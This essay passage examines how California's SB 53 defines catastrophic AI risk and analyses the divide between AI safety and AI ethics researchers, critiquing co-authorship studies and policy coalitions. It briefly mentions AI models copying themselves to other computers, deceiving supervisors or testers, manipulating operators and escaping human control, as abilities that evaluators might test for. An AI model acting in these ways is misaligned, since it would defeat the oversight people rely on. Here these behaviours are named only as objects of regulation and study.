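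SB 53 also doesn't say how probable a harm must be to count as a "foreseeable and material risk." Suppose a company's researchers put the chance that their next model will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8 million expected deaths, far more than from any other hazard a company would be allowed to create. But the company's lawyers might call the risk speculative, and the researchers would have no accident statistics to support their estimate. Each company writes its own thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so this argument would take place largely inside the company.

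A law that used Bostrom's definition would be worse in one respect, because no court could ever find that the harm had occurred. The closest part of the Sanders–Casar summary covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". An evaluator cannot safely let a model try this, so a prosecutor would have to rely on tests of whether the model had lesser abilities, such as copying itself to other computers or deceiving its supervisors, and persuade a jury that together they amounted to the ability to disempower humanity. Drafters who want to prevent extinction therefore have to regulate something smaller that people can observe first.

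Casualty and dollar figures are useful in law because they are observable. An insurer can estimate property damage and a coroner can count the dead without taking a position on superintelligence. The figures also help define terms used elsewhere in the law. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and without a definition a company could claim to have meant something else by the phrase.

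However, the figures matter less in SB 53 than they seem to. The law lets the state punish a developer for failing to publish its framework, breaking its own promises, hiding a reportable incident or making false statements, but not merely for causing a billion dollars of damage. It is enforceable mostly because developers must produce documents, and that duty would work almost as well with a threshold of 100 casualties or of 20. The figures mattered much more in SB 1047, because a developer had to judge whether the risk of reaching them was unreasonable before it released a model.

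Finding out whether a company follows its framework is much harder than checking that the framework exists, which takes minutes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state will have to rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Companies may also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. If the attorney general proves a violation, the maximum penalty for a company with $500 million in annual revenue is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

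## How vocabulary relates to the divide between safety and ethics researchers

California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the harms that AI ethics researchers study, while the EU's "systemic risk" can cover some of them. Many of the experts who advise legislators on such definitions belong to either the AI safety or the AI ethics research community. The two communities use different terms and have quarreled in public for years. A good glossary could help if they mainly misunderstand each other's words, but it would only clarify the disagreement if they differ about which dangers are real.

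### Who writes papers with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure the divide in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialize in ethics, fairness or security. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They then used a language model to discard papers that matched a keyword but were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

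Roytburg and Miller labeled a paper as safety if it had only safety keywords, ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed if it had both. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers, which made up 9.5 percent of the total. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers together. They then linked authors who had written together, excluding anyone with only one paper in the collection. They found that 83.1 percent of the links joined researchers in the same group, a measure known as homophily. If two groups of roughly equal size paired up at random, the figure would be about 50 percent.

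It is unclear how the calculation treated mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of those with two or more papers. Under these definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written a paper together, because that paper would need to have only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Yet about 17 percent of the links are said to join the two fields, so the calculation must have placed mixed authors on one side or the other.

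The paper's other figures confirm that it counted only two groups. It reports that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' links stay within safety and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. For every 100 links between the fields, that implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Links within a field are then 491 of 591, or 83.1 percent, and the total includes none for a mixed group. Roytburg and Miller nevertheless write that four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused" on one field, which cannot be right if half the authors have used both vocabularies.

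Some of the homophily also comes from the method, because the same papers determine both the authors' labels and the links between them. Two doctoral students who have only published together, for example, will always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling separates authors' labels from their papers, so the comparison does not correct for this.

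### Words or subjects?

The study used keywords to identify subjects, so even a perfect count could not show whether vocabulary or subject matter divides the authors. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so two papers about how a bank should explain a rejected loan could be assigned to different fields because of one word. "Hate speech" is an ethics keyword, so an engineer who builds better hate speech filters counts as an ethics researcher even if they have no ties to the ethics community.

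Keywords alone did not reliably identify a paper's topic. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41 percent for the safety keywords and 56 percent for the ethics keywords. The language model later removed irrelevant papers, but the remaining ones kept their keyword labels. The model also assigned a field to each paper it accepted. Repeating the analysis with those fields instead of the keyword labels would easily show how much the result depends on the word lists.

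A comparison with two fields that are not in conflict would also help. Machine translation researchers, for example, mostly co-author papers with each other, but people don't usually regard this as a schism with computer vision.

The paper's claim about bridges between the fields is weaker still. According to its abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of all bridging connections, but the table behind this claim ranks authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. When the labels were shuffled, the figure was 86.4 percent. In most sciences, a few senior people write with many others, so most short chains pass through them however researchers are labelled. Roytburg and Miller also call these connections unusually fragile, but when they removed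 the 200 best-connected authors, the share fell by 37 points in the real network and by 39 in the shuffled one.

The data better support a more modest result, that there is some separation between the two groups. A safety researcher could reach 16.9 percent of ethics researchers within five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. But ethics researchers could reach only 15.0 percent of one another within five steps, so they were slightly closer to safety researchers than to their own colleagues. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, but their data cannot support this because co-authorship does not show why people choose to work together.

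### Which "AI safety"?

Other studies of the field reach different conclusions, largely because they mean different things by "AI safety".

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The most common concern was noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails on blurred photographs. The least common was "undesirable behavior", the category that included the few papers on existential risk. They argue that presenting AI safety as mainly about extinction excludes researchers with other motives, misleads the public and makes people who doubt the extinction scenarios resist safety measures in general.

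The review's search terms helped produce its result. It covered AI papers containing forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is an ordinary word in statistics. Many of the people who wrote those papers may never have called themselves AI safety researchers. The review also left out online forums and most papers that were not peer-reviewed, where people worried about extinction often publish, and its search ended in November 2023. It is good evidence that much technical work on safety has nothing to do with extinction, but it cannot show what people who describe their own work as "AI safety" mostly care about.

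*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI safety community built on effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, and sustained by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A computer science student might join a reading group, get career advice on a forum and end up at an AI company, still reading the same forum. On this account, friendships, jobs and grants hold the community together, and people pick up the shared vocabulary along the way. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly describes researchers who built an intellectual ecosystem outside universities and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths by doing so.

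The best check on the keyword method is a later paper, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), because it sorted papers by where they came from. The ethics group had 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences. The safety group had 1,780 papers from the earlier review, 35 safety organizations, and various individuals. One of the two authors then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and three remedies.

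A common vocabulary would not remove the differences in what ethics and safety researchers studied and how they worked. Ethics papers were almost the only ones to cover workplace management by algorithm, data collection without consent, and people's inability to appeal an automated decision. Self-improving systems, collusion between systems, and tampering by outsiders with a system's reward signals came up almost only in safety papers. Ethics researchers also often involved the people affected in their studies, which safety researchers hardly ever did.

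But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both groups study, including unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance. On these shared topics, differences in vocabulary do make it harder for each group to find the other's work. For example, researchers in both fields want to know why a model produced its answer. Ethics researchers tend to write about "explanations", which help someone hold the operator to account after a failure, while safety researchers write about "mechanistic interpretability", which should help engineers prevent the failure. The purposes differ, but some of the methods are the same, so a researcher who searches for only one term will miss relevant papers that use the other.

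The two groups' abstracts have also become more alike, mostly because safety papers have moved toward the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound similar. Both fields have also turned to studying the same chatbots since 2022, which would bring their language closer even without any contact between them.

| Study | What counted as AI safety | What it found |
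|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | Conference papers with safety keywords | Authors mostly write with others in their field |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | AI papers with forms of "safe", "robust" or "align" | Mostly practical engineering, little on extinction |
| Ahmed and colleagues | People connected by forums, careers, forecasts and prizes | A close community with roots in effective altruism |
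| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | The earlier review plus the output of selected labs and individuals | Distinct subjects with substantial overlap |

Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition of AI safety, nearly all the ethics papers would also count as safety research. The divide would then be within AI safety, between the same two groups of people.

### The distraction argument

Ethics researchers' main complaint is that talk of extinction takes resources away from people whom AI is already harming. Warnings about the end of humanity attract a great deal of the limited money, talent and political attention, which leaves less for people whom a faulty algorithm has denied a job or a loan. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger. Companies may welcome the delay, since regulators who focus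 on future superintelligence have less time to inspect current products.

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) argues that effective altruism's influence on AI research has created a race to build harmful systems. She also describes the movement as overwhelmingly white and male. Critics who share her view suspect that prosperous people worry about extinction because it is the one AI disaster certain to affect them.

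Some definitions of longtermism favor its critics. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) explains longtermism as giving the probability of extinction more weight than present improvements such as building a hospital. Many longtermists would accept this example as fair, but a reader who first encounters the idea as a choice against hospitals is unlikely to be persuaded by it.

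Safety researchers have several replies. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports the bluntest, that fixing only today's algorithms may be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Some dispute that their side has more money. Others object that critics answer them with insults, calling language models "spicy autocorrect" instead of explaining why more capable successors would stay under control.

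Another reply is that the two kinds of work can support each other. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote that many principles relevant to existential safety have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics that could lead to fruitful collaboration. For example, an independent audit could look for both discrimination and signs that a model deceives its testers.

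The argument depends partly on how likely people think a loss of control is, which Bristow and colleagues identify as one of the root differences between the camps. Someone who considers it practically impossible will regard any money spent on it as wasted, while someone who puts the chance at 5 percent will think current spending is absurdly low. The fact that attention is limited doesn't resolve their disagreement, because it applies equally to both subjects.

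This objection does not rule out a narrower version of the argument, which is that even if the danger is real, officials may give it too much weight because it is dramatic or because the companies that describe it have good access to ministers. This version could be tested by checking whether an institution spends less on present harms as its spending on catastrophic risk rises.

The evidence so far is thin and mixed. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign of distraction in individual readers, but they did not study budgets. When Britain renamed its AI institute, it left bias to programs with far less money, as the argument predicts. In the United States, NIST removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its research agreement in the same revision, so the two had a common opponent and neither had crowded out the other. Research output does not suggest crowding out either. In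 the co-authorship study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the yearly number of papers grew from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, and the papers over the whole period divided almost evenly between the fields. However, the even split partly reflects the choice of conferences, and paper counts are weak evidence of which field has ministers' attention.

Safety researchers, for their part, complain that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" give an engineer nothing definite to build, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. The criticism fits some manifestos but not the field as a whole. The 2026 survey of papers found that audits and new technical standards were among the remedies that ethics researchers studied most.

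### Proposals for working together

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best-known early appeal for cooperation in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They called the split between the two camps a mistake and asked researchers to pay more attention to how immediate and distant problems are connected.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone criticized the terms "near-term" and "long-term" for mixing up four questions: whether a researcher studies present or much more advanced systems, whether the effects come soon or late, how certain the effects are, and how extreme they are. A concern can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. For example, a government that installs facial recognition cameras today is using existing technology, but the cameras could help it stay in power for fifty years.

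Their vocabulary did not replace the old one. Four years later, Bristow and colleagues still found "near term" and "long term" in common use, and objected that the first can sound belittling and the second self-congratulatory. They could not find neutral names for the two groups either, because "ethics" wrongly suggests that longtermism is not an ethical position, and reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a wrongful arrest is not a matter of safety. They settled on "Ethics" and "Alignment", capitalized to mark them as stereotypes.

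In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that the two camps could cooperate on particular policies, such as protecting the quality of public debate from AI, without changing their words or beliefs. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People can agree to protect an endangered species, for example, although one values it for its beauty, another for its possible use in medicine and a third for religious reasons. The weakness of such agreements is that these different reasons matter again when somebody has to settle the details. A person worried about election lies and a person worried about machines that manipulate their operators may both support a rule on AI persuasion, then disagree about which systems it should cover.

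Institutions have since begun to bring the camps together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has both words in its name, and Roytburg and Miller presented their study at its second conference, in 2026. They noted that even the association's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would call that "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a venue but talk past each other. They prefer "critical bridging", in which the two sides work on shared problems while stating openly where they cannot agree. They concede that confrontation may sometimes be more useful, if a compromise would only help companies look responsible.

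Nobody has properly tested any of these proposals or compared groups that adopted a common vocabulary with groups that kept their own. The association might have arisen without any of the papers.

### The same policy in different words

The record of safety and ethics researchers on policy suggests that they can pursue the same aim while using different terms, though they find it hard to sign the same document.

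The clearest failure was the pause letter of March 2023, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures and an angry response from ethics researchers. Gebru and her co-authors, whose 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models the letter had cited, said they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as systems for marking synthetic media, but that fearmongering and hype about AI overshadowed them. In this case wording, or at least framing, kept people from endorsing measures they supported. But they also opposed the letter's priorities, so different wording alone might not have won them over.

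About two weeks later, Gebru joined more than 50 other experts and organizations in urging the EU to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act. Their statement, published by the AI Now Institute, emphasized harms that such systems were already causing. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, was lobbying for the same change because it feared what more powerful systems might do. The final act covers general-purpose models, though the two campaigns may have mattered less than ChatGPT, which had made it hard for legislators to leave such models out.

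Something similar happened in the United States in 2025, when Congress considered barring states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. Civil rights groups and labor organizations opposed the plan because it would block protections against discrimination and abusive deepfakes. Groups worried about catastrophic risk opposed it because it would block bills on frontier models. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the plan. The margin was too large for either camp to claim it had been decisive, and many Republicans had their own reasons, including states' rights and child safety. Opposing a measure together is also easier than writing a law together, because the members of the coalition don't have to agree on a definition.

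Sometimes the obstacle was access. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, more than 100 organizations and individuals, including trade unions, complained in an open letter that the British government had shut out the people AI affected most. A broader definition of "safety" would not have satisfied them without an invitation to the summit.

The word "safety" has not always kept ethics researchers away either. Alondra Nelson, who had objected in 2023 to the narrow meaning of AI safety, contributed to the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. The report also has a section on bias, contrary to Roytburg and Miller's claim that it largely neglected the subject.

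### A shared taxonomy

Several groups have tried to write a shared list of risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024) reviewed earlier classifications and combined them in one database and taxonomy, which covers both discrimination and AI systems that escape control. An official can use such a list without first siding with safety or ethics researchers, but the list does not rank the risks by funding priority.

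In *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security needed most. Their agenda included a standard taxonomy, which ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The cost-effectiveness score accounted for how hard a project would be and how much others were already doing, so the experts seem to have considered a common vocabulary worth the effort but not one of the most important needs. They were mostly thinking about security, and fairness researchers might have ranked it differently.

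Gekker and colleagues want to reduce confusion over terms such as "AI security", which can mean either protecting a model from hackers or the effect of AI on national security. They propose a glossary that records rival definitions, workshops that include both safety and ethics researchers, a review of ambiguous terms in existing laws, and surveys of how different groups use the main words. They would also test whether the new definitions improve understanding. The earlier bridging proposals included no such test.

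They warn against standardizing terms too early, because some disputes over terms reflect real differences in assumptions or goals. A senator could learn from a glossary that two witnesses mean different things by "alignment". She would still have to decide which witness to believe about the chance that a future model escapes human control. She would also have to decide how much of this year's budget should go to people already denied loans by an algorithm.
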